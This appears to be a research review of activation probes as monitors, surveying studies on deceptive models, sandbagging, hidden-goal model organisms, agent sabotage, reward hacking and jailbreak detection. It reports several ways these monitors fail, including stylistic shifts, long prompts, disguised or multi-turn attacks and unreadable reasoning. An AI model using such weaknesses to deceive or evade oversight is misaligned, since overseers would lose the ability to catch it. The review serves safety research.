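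This probe also reversed in two longer conversations. In one, the model discussed its own consciousness. In the other, it praised the spiritual power of chakras and finally described itself as a god. The probe still worked on general facts, but its margin became negative on questions about the conversation's subject. The model's answers changed in a similar way.

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | Correct after the conversation |
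|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% in both conversations |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

The researchers replayed both conversations from existing scripts as if the model had written them, but a conversation that Gemma did take part in gave similar results. In a script where two language models argued about whether they were conscious, the probe's readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Science-fiction stories on similar themes had much less effect. Lampinen and colleagues therefore suggest that the representations change with the role the model is playing, and that its underlying knowledge has not necessarily changed. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and small in the 4-billion-parameter one.

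The study covers few conversations, and because the researchers recorded activations after supplying an answer, they could not easily test whether these representations cause the model's answers. In separate experiments, they steered the model before it answered, and the same intervention could have opposite effects at different points in a conversation. They did not establish what mechanism produces the changes.

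Training a probe on more contexts may help, but the opposite-day training shows that a probe can handle one kind of reversal and still fail on another. Before relying on a probe in long conversations, researchers can insert questions with known answers at several points and check the probe's readings on them. At least some of these questions should be about the conversation's subject, because questions about general facts alone would not have revealed the reversal in Gemma.

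## Deceptive answers: whether a probe works outside its training data

A truth probe can at best detect that a statement conflicts with what the model represents as true, but deception involves more than that. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else to achieve some outcome. This definition excludes honest mistakes. It also excludes the lines a model writes for a liar in a play, because the model is only following instructions.

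Researchers need labeled examples of deceptive answers to train and test a probe. To label an answer as deceptive, they have to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, and they can rarely determine either from a transcript. Many published results therefore come from models that researchers told to lie, and it is uncertain how well probes trained on these examples work on other data. Researchers call a difference between the training data and the data a probe is later used on a distribution shift.

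### Labelling an answer as deceptive

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrow a distinction from research on animals between learned responses and strategic behaviour, which depends on a guess about what someone else believes. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining opens the door, with no idea of what its owner believes. A poker player who bluffs is acting on a guess about the opponent's beliefs. A language model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users named Alice is probably more like the dog. To find out, a researcher would have to change what the other party knows and see whether the behaviour changes to match.

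Role-play is a more common problem, because assistants seldom deceive anyone unless researchers give them a role in a story. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark of honesty under pressure, the model plays a secret service agent who has a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if it were fiction. MASK would still label the answer dishonest. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, which it rarely did for prompts from real products.

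A prompt can also change what a model believes. After a system prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, getting it to say otherwise was very hard, but in the MASK scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing was nearly always enough to change its answer. Gemini may therefore have been sincere when it claimed to be Qwen, although a researcher who knew its real identity would have labelled the claim a lie.

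One response is to drop intent and look for lies, meaning statements that the model itself believes to be false. Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) takes this approach and includes both models instructed to lie and models trained to lie. This still requires establishing what the model believes. In one of the benchmark's settings, a model counts as lying if it answers a multiple-choice question correctly under harmless phrasings but wrongly when the user announces a harmful purpose. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) used another model to check the answer key for the Llama 3.3 70B examples. The checking model disagreed with the key on 13 percent of the examples labelled honest and 34 percent of those labelled lies. The checking model makes mistakes too, but if the key's error rate were anywhere near these figures, no detector could score well.

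Even with a correct answer key, it would be unclear whether some of these answers are deceptive. In an earlier version of the same setting, Gemma 3 27B chose a wrong letter and immediately explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, so it was hardly trying to deceive. Claude 3.5 Haiku's wrong answers to users with a harmful purpose are also doubtful examples of deception, since they seem to come from two competing effects on attention rather than a plan to mislead.

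### A probe trained on contrasting instructions

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced the best-known deception probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They trained probes for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on two kinds of data. The first was replies to simple role-playing scenarios. The second used contrasting instructions, and most later work has adopted it.

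*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the contrasting-instructions recipe. One system prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The researchers supply the same factual statement as the model's reply after each prompt and record the activations over its tokens. They leave out the last five tokens, so the activations may cover "The blue whale is the" but not the word that makes the statement true or false. They train the probe, a logistic regression, to predict from these activations which prompt was used. To score a new reply, they average the probe's output over the reply's tokens.

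The labels in this training data record the instruction given to the model. The model doesn't choose the words or deceive anyone, but researchers hope the instruction puts it into the same internal state as real deception.

The Apollo team tested the probes on more realistic scenarios. In one, the model plays a trading bot that has made an illegal trade on a tip and must report to its manager, who asks whether it had inside information. In another, the model deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. The reported AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, which is surprisingly high for a probe trained on sentence fragments unrelated to these scenarios.

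A monitor also needs a threshold for flagging replies. Apollo set it so that 1 percent of replies in ordinary, harmless conversations would trigger a false alarm, and reported catching at least 96 percent of deceptive replies. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code took the 99th percentile of all token scores, whereas the paper's method averages each reply's token scores first and takes the 99th percentile of those averages. After the correction, the share of deceptive replies caught on the role-playing test fell from 96 to 73.2 percent.

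Pooling can set the threshold too low. Suppose 97 of 100 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, all with low scores, and the other three have five tokens each, all with high scores. The high scores make up only 15 of 19,415 tokens, so the 99th percentile falls among the low scores. All three short replies then trigger an alarm, making the false-alarm rate 3 percent instead of the intended 1 percent.

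*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) separately reproduced the result with the same model and role-playing test, reaching an AUROC of 0.963 and catching 86.7 percent of deceptive replies at the 1 percent threshold. The ranking of replies therefore seems reliable, but the share caught depends on details that are easy to overlook. The Apollo researchers had warned that the choice of threshold was unstable.

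### When a high AUROC hides weak detection

AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, while a monitor uses only one, usually a strict one. Suppose 2 percent of honest replies score above every lie and the other 98 percent score below every lie. The AUROC is 0.98, yet a threshold that flags only 1 percent of honest replies catches no lies.

*AgentDecept* (2026) reports a less extreme case. Its probe for falsified claims by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the falsifying runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, but only 18.9 percent when the threshold allowed them on 1 percent.

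In the same experiment, the agent was a Gemini model, but the activations came from GLM-4.7-Flash, another company's model, as it processed a record of what the agent had done. GLM's activations can contain Gemini's intentions only where the record reveals them. The AUROC of 0.979 therefore shows how well a probe can perform when the text of the record is its only source of information about the agent.

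### Comparing probes with judges that read the text

If the text is enough to detect deception, a simpler method is to give the transcript to a second language model and ask it whether the first one is lying. In 2025, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim compared a text-only monitor with the same monitor assisted by a probe. This comparison is more useful than the probe's accuracy alone, because an accurate probe could still catch only lies that the monitor would catch anyway. According to Natarajan and colleagues, Parrack's team also confirmed that the probes rely on spurious correlations. Such probes often flag harmless fiction and role-play.

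In a broader comparison, Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute instructed 31 open models, with 2 billion to about a trillion parameters, to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie. They used 64 different prompts of each kind. The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, saw the conversation and any written reasoning but not the system prompt. The scores below are balanced accuracies, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so guessing scores 0.5.

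| Model | Writes out its reasoning | Apollo-style probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 3 27B | No | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Yes | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Yes | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The judge did best on models that reason in writing before they answer, probably because a model instructed to lie often mentions those instructions in its reasoning. Without the reasoning, a false answer to a trivia question looks like an ordinary mistake, and the judge performed close to chance. The judge is therefore the better detector as long as models reason openly, but the probe does not need the reasoning and would become more valuable if models stopped writing it out.

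Both kinds of detector tended to work better on more capable models. This is encouraging, but the researchers had asked for every lie in this comparison.

### Matching the instruction to the lie

Apollo's instructions were only one way of describing honesty and deception. Natarajan and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, factual statements, layers and choices of tokens. The instructions explained 70.6 percent of the variation in performance, and no other factor explained more than 3 percent. The result for Llama 3.3 70B was almost the same, at 71.0 percent.

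They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the resulting probes on ten datasets. The table gives AUROCs for five of the datasets.

| Test set | Original instructions | Best specialized instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing a questioner of a false identity | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
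| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, contradicting known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten sets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

On the known-facts set, the original probe did worse than guessing. The specialized probes did better than the original on every dataset, but the researchers picked the best one for each dataset after seeing the results. When they chose a single probe in advance, using a few examples from three of the datasets, the average score rose only from 0.689 to 0.721.

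Choosing a specialized probe in advance sometimes works. Natarajan and colleagues generated new test data for each of the 16 kinds of deception, and the matching probe beat the original one in 12 cases. It was among the best three probes for its own kind in only eight. They conclude that organizations should decide which kinds of deception they are worried about and train probes for those. That advice is reasonable for a company with a specific worry, but less helpful to someone who doesn't know which kinds of deception to expect.

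They also conclude that these probes detect the intent to deceive, because changing the instructions has a much larger effect than changing the subject of the statements. This inference is weaker because the instruction is the only difference between the two classes in the training data. Changing it would have a large effect whether the probe detects intent or only the fact that someone has told the model to deceive.

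One of their examples fits the second explanation better. A system prompt told the model to speak for Boeing and protect its reputation, even by leaving things out. An airline executive then asked whether the company had known about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. The model answered truthfully. The original probe still flagged the answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions about overt lies did not.

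### Pirates, sarcasm and the identity of the speaker

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) studied how answering style affects deception probes on four sizes of Gemma 3. The probes were trained on factual questions that the models answered under instructions to be honest or to give false answers, and they separated honest from false answers almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.998. When the models answered in eight styles, including those of a pirate, Shakespeare and a sarcastic speaker, the average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485, slightly worse than guessing, for the 27-billion-parameter one.

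Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the AUROC on the other four to 0.979 in the smaller model and 0.983 in the larger one. The activations already contained the information, but the original probes had relied on a pattern that held only in plain prose. This may be partly because the information is spread over several directions. A probe limited to one dimension reached an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.80, while probes with five dimensions exceeded 0.90 at every model size.

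However, the restored probes may still not detect lies. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that the models sometimes answered correctly despite their instructions, so between 29 and 41 percent of the replies labelled deceptive in the plain-prose data may not have been deceptive. If a third of the "deceptive" answers were true, a probe that responded to the instruction could still separate the classes almost perfectly, but one that responded to false answers could not.

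A detector can also learn to recognize which model wrote an answer instead of whether the answer is deceptive. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector of deliberate underperformance that used numerical summaries of the text instead of the model's activations. It caught 89 percent of cases when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, but 2 percent when they came from the same model, because it had learned to recognize the models. Activation probes face the same risk whenever a dataset pairs one model's lies with another's honest answers.

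More flexible detectors also do worse outside their training data. In a post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic describes fine-tuning whole models to classify their own lies, which researchers had elicited in 12 settings. The detectors reached an AUROC of 0.95 on the kinds of lies they were trained on, but only about 0.70 to 0.75 on new kinds. Simply asking a larger model often worked better.

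### Discarding the directions that do not transfer

If a probe relies on shortcuts, removing them from its input should help it work on new data. Suppose an activation has two numbers, where the first measures theatrical tone and the second measures conflict with what the model knows. In role-play data, deceptive replies are at (3, 1) and honest ones are at (−3, −1). A probe that uses the difference of means, (6, 2), as its direction depends mostly on tone. In a set of business reports, false ones are blander, at (−1, 1), and honest ones are at (1, −1). The probe scores the false reports −4 and the honest ones 4, so it misclassifies both. A probe using only the second number would classify both datasets correctly.

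Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, applied this idea to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a probe on Apollo's role-playing data and tested it on three other Apollo datasets. In the first, the trading bot has to confirm or deny its conduct. In the second, it writes a report. In the third, the model underperforms on purpose.

They broke the role-playing activations into principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, and kept the first 100. They then searched for a useful subset by adding one component at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved the probe on the new dataset. This search needs labelled examples from that dataset, so it shows only what is possible. To avoid needing those labels, they also had a language model read the most extreme examples for each component, describe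 what the component seemed to represent and rate how well it would carry over. They kept the 19 highest-rated components.

| Test set | All activations | 19 components chosen from descriptions | Components chosen with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider-trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Deliberate underperformance | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

On the third test, confirming or denying the trade, the ordinary probe already scored 0.874, so there was little room to improve. The searched versions needed only 8 to 15 components on average, and most of these were not the ones the ordinary probe weighted most heavily. The role-playing data therefore contains a signal that transfers, but training on that data alone does not isolate it. The descriptions recovered most of the possible gain for the insider-trading reports but only a quarter of it for underperformance, so the method is promising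 but not dependable.

### Models trained to lie

None of these shifts involves the case that most worries safety researchers, in which a model acquires a hidden aim in training and conceals it. Researchers imitate this case with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known problem. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of the models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to deny a habit may simply have learned to repeat the denial, without believing it to be false.

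They therefore trained 13 new models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. These models mention the secret in their written reasoning but deny it in their answers. One kind assumes that the user is a woman. When a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to the bakery, the model writes "allée", the feminine form, but when asked directly, it says it has no information about the user's gender. Acting on the secret in tasks unlike the training examples is evidence that a model holds the belief and hasn't only learned to deny it. The Qwen 3.5 models did this in 60 percent of held-out cases and the Qwen 3.6 models in 78 percent.

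| Detector | Lying on instruction | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo-style probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe on the answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier using answers to unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

These figures are median balanced accuracies. The first two detectors' scores fell for different reasons. When the researchers put the gender secret in a system prompt instead of training it in, the Apollo-style probe was still at chance, so it could not detect this kind of lie even without the training. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the prompted version, which suggests that training weakened the signal it relies on. The thresholds also account for part of the decline, since both probes still had an AUROC of 0.75 on the trained models.

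The judge that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, but the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, which favours such a judge. More generally, researchers need some way of detecting a lie to prove that a model is lying, so their test cases will always be ones that at least one method can detect.

### Training on 163,016 transcripts

The most successful attempt so far to overcome these failures is *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), which uses far more varied data. Its 163,016 transcripts come from 28 sources, including ordinary chats, deception games and agents that misreport what their tools returned. Nearly all the false statements contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the labels don't depend on guesses about one model's beliefs. Most examples end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?"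 and a yes-or-no answer.

The researchers trained linear probes at several layers and averaged them. They also trained more complex probes, including a small transformer that combines information from many layers and tokens. They tested the probes on agents that had a legitimate task and, in some runs, a secret second one. After each action, they inserted a question about whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, supplied "Yes" and "No" as answers, and compared the probe's scores for the two.

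On one set of such tasks, SHADE-Arena, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best text monitor. The monitors saw the agents' actions but not their reasoning, so this does not contradict the judge's lead in the earlier comparison. On Qwen3.5-397B, one probe flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotaging steps than the monitor at a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The researchers set the threshold on the test data itself, so this result does not show whether a threshold set on ordinary chat would work on these tasks.

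On Kimi K3, the more complex probes scored 0.98 and the averaged linear probes 0.89, but on the other large models all the designs scored within 0.05 of one another. Performance was still improving when the training data ran out, so variety in the data seems to have contributed at least as much as the design of the probe.

### Telling a lie from its usual company

To find out what a probe detects, researchers need to test it on pairs of examples that differ in whether the model is lying but match in everything else the probe could use to tell them apart. High scores on new datasets are encouraging, but they don't show whether the probe detects lying or something that tends to occur with it.

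| The probe might detect | A test that keeps it constant |
|---|---|
| An instruction to deceive | True and false answers to the same prompt |
| The subject | The same question to two models, only one of which has something to hide |
| The identity of the model | One model, asked about a secret it has and a secret it lacks |
| A style of writing | Styles that were absent from the training data |

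Probes trained on contrasting instructions do badly on the first test, judging by the Boeing example and by the models that answered truthfully when told to lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a version of this test using questions that a model answered the same way ten times out of ten. They added a hint pointing to a different answer and sampled until they had one answer that followed the hint and one that didn't. Their best probes separated the two well on all but the smallest models. The instruction can't explain this separation, though a probe might have detected agreement with the hint.

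The second test used two model organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. With the reasoning removed, their transcripts have the same structure, and a reader could not tell which is which. The probe's AUROC was 0.995. This result alone could reflect a difference between the two models, as with the detector that learned model identity. The third test rules that out by comparing denials from a single model. The AUROC in that test was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of eight organisms. Most of the eight came from the collection on which earlier probes had failed.

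These results are the best evidence to date that a probe can detect a model's own view of what it is saying. But the researchers also tested a measure that requires no probe, which is how much more probability the model gave to admitting the lie than to denying it. This measure did about as well, with a median AUROC over the eight organisms of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the probe.

The weakest result, an AUROC of 0.63, was for a model trained to do badly at mathematics and deny it. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this model may not believe it has the habit until it sees an example, and the AUROC rose to 0.93 when they added one to the conversation. They may be right, but without separate evidence of what the model believes, one could explain away almost any missed lie in the same way.

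A probe that passed every test in the table would still only detect false statements. It would miss an agent that misleads people with carefully chosen truths, and it might flag an actor's lines. A test of intent would have to vary what the listener knows, as with the dog at the door, and check whether the probe responds more strongly when a false statement could fool the listener. Spontaneous lies would suit this test better than instructed ones. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) trains probes on each kind and tests them on the other, and reports that the ability to detect deception and the ability to control it do not always occur together.

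A last experiment by Hollinsworth and colleagues shows a limit to what questioning a model about its aims can reveal. They trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud company and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free-tier customers. The probe caught 94 percent of the model's false denials to enterprise customers. The model gave the same denial when free-tier customers asked the same question, but the probe flagged 2 percent of those denials.

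## Harmful requests: probes as monitors in deployed systems

Companies that run language models want to know when users ask for help with cyberattacks or weapons. Detecting these requests is easier in one respect than detecting deception, because an expert can usually tell that a request is harmful by reading it, without having to establish what a model believes. A second language model can also read the request and is often at least as accurate as a probe, so the main argument for using probes here is that they need less compute.

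Google DeepMind and Anthropic both described such probes in January 2026. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. That work led to probes in public versions of Gemini. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for Claude, which covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

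### Why a probe is cheap

A monitor that reads text has to run a second model over the whole conversation, which can double the cost of the service if that model is about as capable as the first. A probe avoids nearly all of this work because it uses activations the first model has already computed to reply.

A dot product takes one multiplication and one addition per number, so a probe on a residual stream of 4,096 numbers needs about 8,200 operations per token. If the model has 46 layers and the probe uses all of them, it needs

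2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 operations per token

A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so even a small one with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token. That is more than 20,000 times as many as the all-layer probe needs and about a million times as many as the single-layer one. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) also reports a roughly millionfold reduction in computation. Its probes recognized conversations that might lead to significant harm about as well as medium-sized language models did.

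These figures don't include training the probe. A company usually has to train a new one whenever it replaces the model, because a different model has different activations.

### Combining scores from many tokens

A probe can score every token, but the monitor has to make one decision about the whole request. The simplest method is to average the scores, as Apollo's deception probes do. In a long prompt, however, a short harmful passage may raise the average too little to trigger the monitor.

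Suppose a harmless token scores −1, each of the 50 tokens in a harmful passage scores 4, and the monitor flags any prompt with a total score above 0. The last column below shows a harmless prompt in which one token happens to score 8.

| Method | Harmful, 100 tokens | Harmful, 100,000 tokens | Harmless, 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 1.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Highest single token | 4 | 4 | 8 |
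| Highest moving average | 4 | 4 | 3.5 |
| Highest average over 10 tokens in a row | 4 | 4 | −0.1 |

The moving average in the third row is half the current token's score plus half the previous moving average. One outlier is enough to push it above the threshold. Only the last method classifies all three prompts correctly.

Another option is to let training decide which tokens matter. An attention probe, in its simplest form, computes

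score = Σ_j w_j · (v · y_j), where w_j = exp(q · y_j) / Σ_k exp(q · y_k)

Here y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network has processed it, and training sets the vectors q and v. The weights w_j add up to 1, so the harmless tokens in a long prompt can still outweigh a harmful passage. If each harmful token gets 148 times the weight of a harmless one, the 50 harmful tokens get 99 percent of the total weight in the 100-token prompt but only 7 percent in the 100,000-token prompt.

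The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected applies these weights within a window of 10 tokens, slides the window along the prompt and takes the highest result. They trained it only on short prompts. For the long-input test, they surrounded requests with code from public repositories. The harmless prompts in this test averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
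|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe with 10-token windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe with plain averaging missed almost every attack. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, partly because the long prompts' activations did not fit in the chips' memory.

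Switching from the averaged linear probe to the best design lowered the overall error by 3.9 percentage points, while picking the best of 100 training runs typically lowered it by only 0.3. Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score. After about 2,500 attempts, it found designs that also use the highest-scoring tokens, and the best of these did about as well as the selected probe.

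The other tests also differed from the training data, so they measure how well the probe copes with distribution shift.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary short prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 26.3% | 13.5% |
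| Known jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 42.5% | 20.7% |

To compare detectors, the researchers combined their error rates, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. The weighted error was 2.64 percent for the selected probe, 2.04 percent for Flash and 3.71 percent for the smaller Flash Lite. The probe comes close to Flash, a capable language model, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it misses about twice as many of the attacks that develop gradually or are disguised. Attackers can also optimise against a probe, as they can against other monitors, and none of these designs does much to prevent it.

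### Scoring a reply as the model writes it

Google DeepMind's study covers only the user's prompts. Some requests look harmless until the model answers them, so Anthropic's probe also scores the reply as the model writes it and can trigger a check partway through. The probe is linear and uses the activations of all layers together. In use, it keeps a moving average of its scores, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

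Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to something dangerous. The activations over the shared beginning are identical, but one copy is labeled "harmful" and the other "harmless". Ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 50 percent for the shared beginning, although nothing in it is harmful.

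Cunningham and colleagues avoid this in two steps. They first average the probe's scores over 16 tokens in a row, so that a single odd token has little effect. Then they weight the training loss at each position t by

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

where z_t is the averaged score. If the averaged scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 3, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. In a harmful exchange, low scores at the beginning therefore add almost nothing to the loss as long as the harmful part scores high. In a harmless exchange, one confident false alarm supplies nearly all of the loss. This suits a monitor that can cut off a reply after a single alarm.

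The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people tried to get around Claude's safeguards. They set every classifier to flag 0.1 percent of the conversations in WildChat, a public dataset. The probe missed about 1.4 percent of the attacks. It did nearly as well as a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 fine-tuned for the task, and better than a fine-tuned language model a third of Haiku's size. Probes that used fewer layers did worse, which is a reason to question the common practice of choosing one layer.

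However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the fine-tuned classifiers did. The researchers also cut the test exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform on prompts fifty times as long. A moving average should still detect a harmful passage in a long text, but a longer text gives it more chances to raise a false alarm, as happened with the moving average in Google DeepMind's test.

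### A hundred harmful requests in a million

Even a low false-alarm rate can be a serious problem when harmful requests are rare. Suppose 100 requests in a million are harmful, and a probe catches 95 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. It flags

0.95 × 100 = 95 harmful requests
0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999 harmless requests

The probe would flag about 10,100 requests, of which fewer than 1 percent are harmful. If the company refused them all, it would refuse more than 100 legitimate requests for each harmful one. Catching every harmful request would add only five to the 95 the probe already catches. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent would help much more, but more than 90 percent of the flagged requests would still be harmless.

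The company could instead send the flagged requests to a language model for a second review. This model would check only about 1 percent of the traffic. The table is based on the assumption that it recognizes 95 percent of the harmful requests it receives.

| Monitor | Requests flagged | Harmful among them | Share that is harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 10,094 | 95 | 0.9% |
| Second check with 1% false alarms | 190 | 90 | 47% |
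| Second check with 10% false alarms | 1,090 | 90 | 8% |

The last row is probably more realistic than the one above it. The only harmless requests that reach the second model are those the probe wrongly flagged, and many of these will look suspicious to any reader. In the tests on cyberattacks, Gemini 2.5 Flash raised false alarms on 0.3 percent of ordinary prompts but on 14.1 percent of harmless security questions. Multiplying the two stages' average false-alarm rates would therefore underestimate the combined rate.

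The second check also can't catch the five harmful requests that the probe missed. A company can reduce that number by lowering the probe's threshold, since a false alarm at this stage takes some computation but doesn't cause a refusal. If the probe caught 99 percent of harmful requests and flagged 5 percent of harmless ones, the second model would have to process about 50,000 requests. If it wrongly flagged 1 percent of the harmless requests it received, the system would flag 94 harmful requests instead of 90, and about 500 harmless ones instead of 100.

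### Passing doubtful cases to a second model

Anthropic's system uses a low first threshold of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues ran it on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, a trial that records a system's decisions without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5 percent of the traffic to a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. For these exchanges, the final score was

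0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The whole system would have refused 0.05 percent of requests. Out of a million requests, 55,000 would get a second check and 500 would be refused. Nobody knows how many of the million would be harmful, but if only 100 were, at least 400 of the refusals would be mistakes.

Keeping the probe's score in the final decision improves accuracy because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Two text classifiers produce more similar results, so combining them helped less.

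The probe replaced a small language model that had screened all traffic in an earlier two-stage system. The small model cost about a third as much to run as the second-stage classifier. If it costs 1 unit per exchange and the classifier costs 3, the average costs are

small model first, 10 percent escalated: 1 + 0.10 × 3 = 1.3
probe first, 5.5 percent escalated: 0 + 0.055 × 3 = 0.165

The second system uses about one-eighth as much compute as the earlier one, which matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report. Most of the saving comes from removing the small model, which used 77 percent of the earlier system's compute.

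The comparison covers four systems. In the table, "serious vulnerability" means an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of the eight test questions about weapons.

| System | Relative cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
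| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 40 times less compute than running one classifier on everything. It also had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities, but one successful attack is too few to show that it is more robust than the two systems before it. Those two refused slightly fewer live requests than it did, while an earlier Anthropic system had a higher refusal rate of 0.38 percent. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe-based system without finding one method that worked on all eight questions.

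Google DeepMind's version uses two thresholds. The monitor passes a request if the probe's score is below the lower threshold, flags it if the score is above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to Gemini 2.5 Flash for a decision. When Flash handled about 8 percent of requests, the combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a combination can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error overlap, so the ranking is uncertain, but the combination is clearly much cheaper.

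With two thresholds, the classifier never checks requests that score above the upper one, so that threshold has to be very strict. If 0.01 percent of the harmless requests in the million scored above it, the monitor would wrongly flag 100 requests, as many as there are harmful ones. Anthropic's design avoids this risk by running the classifier before any refusal.

### Monitoring agents

Later work applies activation monitors to the model's actions as well as users' requests. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) examines agents that pass a test without doing the task, for example by reproducing a memorized solution. Goodfire found such cheating in 50 to 96 percent of runs on common benchmarks in three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max.

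The base-rate problem almost disappears when the behaviour is this common. If 500,000 of a million runs involved cheating, a probe with the same 95 percent detection rate and 1 percent false-alarm rate would flag 475,000 cheating runs and 5,000 honest ones, so about 99 percent of its alarms would be correct.

Goodfire first found a direction for cheating by taking the difference of means on simple synthetic code examples. Ordinary texts that score high along this direction include a passage about processors built to do well on speed tests. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that language models miss when reading an agent's reasoning, and that having a second model read everything would be too slow and expensive. The company sells interpretability software, so an independent test would be useful.

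Low cost is no longer the only argument for monitoring agents with probes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to deploy monitors that use activations.

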